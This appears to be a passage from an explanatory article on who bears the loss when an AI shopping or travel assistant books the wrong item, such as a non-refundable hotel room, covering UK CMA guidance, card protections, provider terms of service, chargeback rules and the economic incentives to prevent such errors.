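The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a similar position on sellers in March 2026. Downes' *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, from the consumer group Which?, describes the CMA's guidance. A retailer is responsible for its AI agent even if another company designed it, and could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if the agent breaks consumer law. The CMA also advises businesses to have people check the agent's decisions, and expects businesses to act quickly when the agent makes mistakes.

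This helps a shopper misled by a retailer's assistant more than one whose own assistant bought the wrong thing. The provider of a personal assistant might still have duties, since Downes says that a company using an AI agent to compare deals must give accurate results. She thinks it is less clear who is responsible if ChatGPT or Gemini misrepresents a product.

It is also unclear whether the usual UK card protections apply to purchases made within an AI platform. Section 75, one of these protections, makes the credit card company share the seller's liability for items costing between £100 and £30,000. Even if Section 75 applied, it might not help someone in the hotel guest's position, because the hotel kept its side of the contract.

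### Asking the assistant's provider

Her best claim is probably against the company that provides the assistant, but the law on that claim is the least settled. According to the analysis on Mondaq, no US statute resolves what happens when an assistant exceeds its authority. Courts would have to look at what the user told the assistant, how it interpreted those instructions and what records exist. She has a good record because the word "refundable" is in the chat.

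The same analysis gives a harder example, in which an assistant books a connecting flight that meets every requirement the user stated but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the provider could reply that its assistant followed the instructions. Most needs that users leave unstated would lead to the same dispute.

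The provider's terms may decide who bears the cost. In *AI Concierge Services*, the law firm Morgan Lewis explains that travel assistants' terms often make users responsible for checking confirmations and limit the company's liability to the amount the user paid for the service. A user with a $20 monthly subscription could recover as little as $20 towards a $250 room, and a user of a free assistant could recover nothing. Courts may not always enforce such terms, and Morgan Lewis finds them less convincing when the company advertises hands-free booking but requires users to verify every detail.

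Her claim would also be much weaker if she had approved the booking. Morgan Lewis expects providers to resist paying travellers who approved an accurate confirmation without reviewing it. If an approval request from Muse or Duet had included the word "non-refundable" and she had tapped yes, the provider would have evidence that she accepted the terms.

Even a full refund may not cover the loss. In one of the firm's examples, the assistant books a hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Rome. If that room cost $250 and a last-minute replacement in Italy costs $750, a full refund would still leave the traveller $500 worse off.

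### Who could have prevented it?

Whoever pays for an error has a reason to prevent it. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 hotel bookings a year for people who asked for a refundable room. It books a non-refundable one 2% of the time, and a tenth of those guests later cancel. Those 200 guests lose $250 each, or $50,000 in total.

A check on refund terms that would prevent all of this for $20,000 a year would be well worth having. But the provider would pay for it, and the guests would get the savings. The provider might still add it to keep customers happy, but nine out of ten affected guests never cancel, and many of them won't notice the mistake.

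The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act includes a rule on typing errors that was meant to encourage businesses to add a confirmation screen. Its examples of electronic agents belong to an online bookshop, a car maker and the car maker's supplier. Businesses like these choose their software and can usually have it changed, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for what it does. When a hotel guest is held responsible for her assistant in the same way, the loss falls on someone who can't reprogram the assistant and could do little to prevent the loss except supervise every purchase.

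The card rules on exceeded authority have the same weakness. They make sense when a cardholder lends her card to her brother, because she knows better than the bank whether he is reliable. She doesn't know an assistant as well as she knows her brother, and its provider knows far more than she does about how often it fails.

The bank and the hotel couldn't easily have prevented the error either, so making them pay wouldn't be much better. When a card company upholds a dispute, the seller usually bears the loss. Sellers with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose their payment processor. Large sellers can pass the risk to the assistant's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. The provider was best placed to prevent this error because its software had both the instruction and the hotel's terms, but a limit on its liability removes much of its financial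 reason to compare them.

Sellers have a good argument for relying on an order that looks valid. Another analysis on Mondaq points out that commerce wouldn't work if every seller had to reconstruct what each customer had told an assistant. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* calls Target's terms a wise precaution as people start to experiment with these tools.

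Providers can argue that users know their own lives best and that nobody can list every condition in advance. If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, some users who had merely changed their minds would blame the assistant. Providers might then make their assistants ask for approval constantly, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating purchases. They could also point out that one lost holiday worth $2,590, as in the earlier budget example, equals nearly eleven years of subscription fees at $20 a month.

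The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider can spread the cost across its subscribers. If one subscriber in 200 had such a loss each year, covering every loss would cost about $13 per subscriber. The other arguments are strong when the assistant could not have known about a need, such as the mother's wish to be home for her child's operation. They are much less convincing for the hotel room, because the user stated the condition and the assistant could have checked it before paying.

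According to the first Mondaq analysis, Visa already requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records. A provider that ignored the word "refundable" might therefore risk a penalty from Visa, but the guest still wouldn't get her $250 back.
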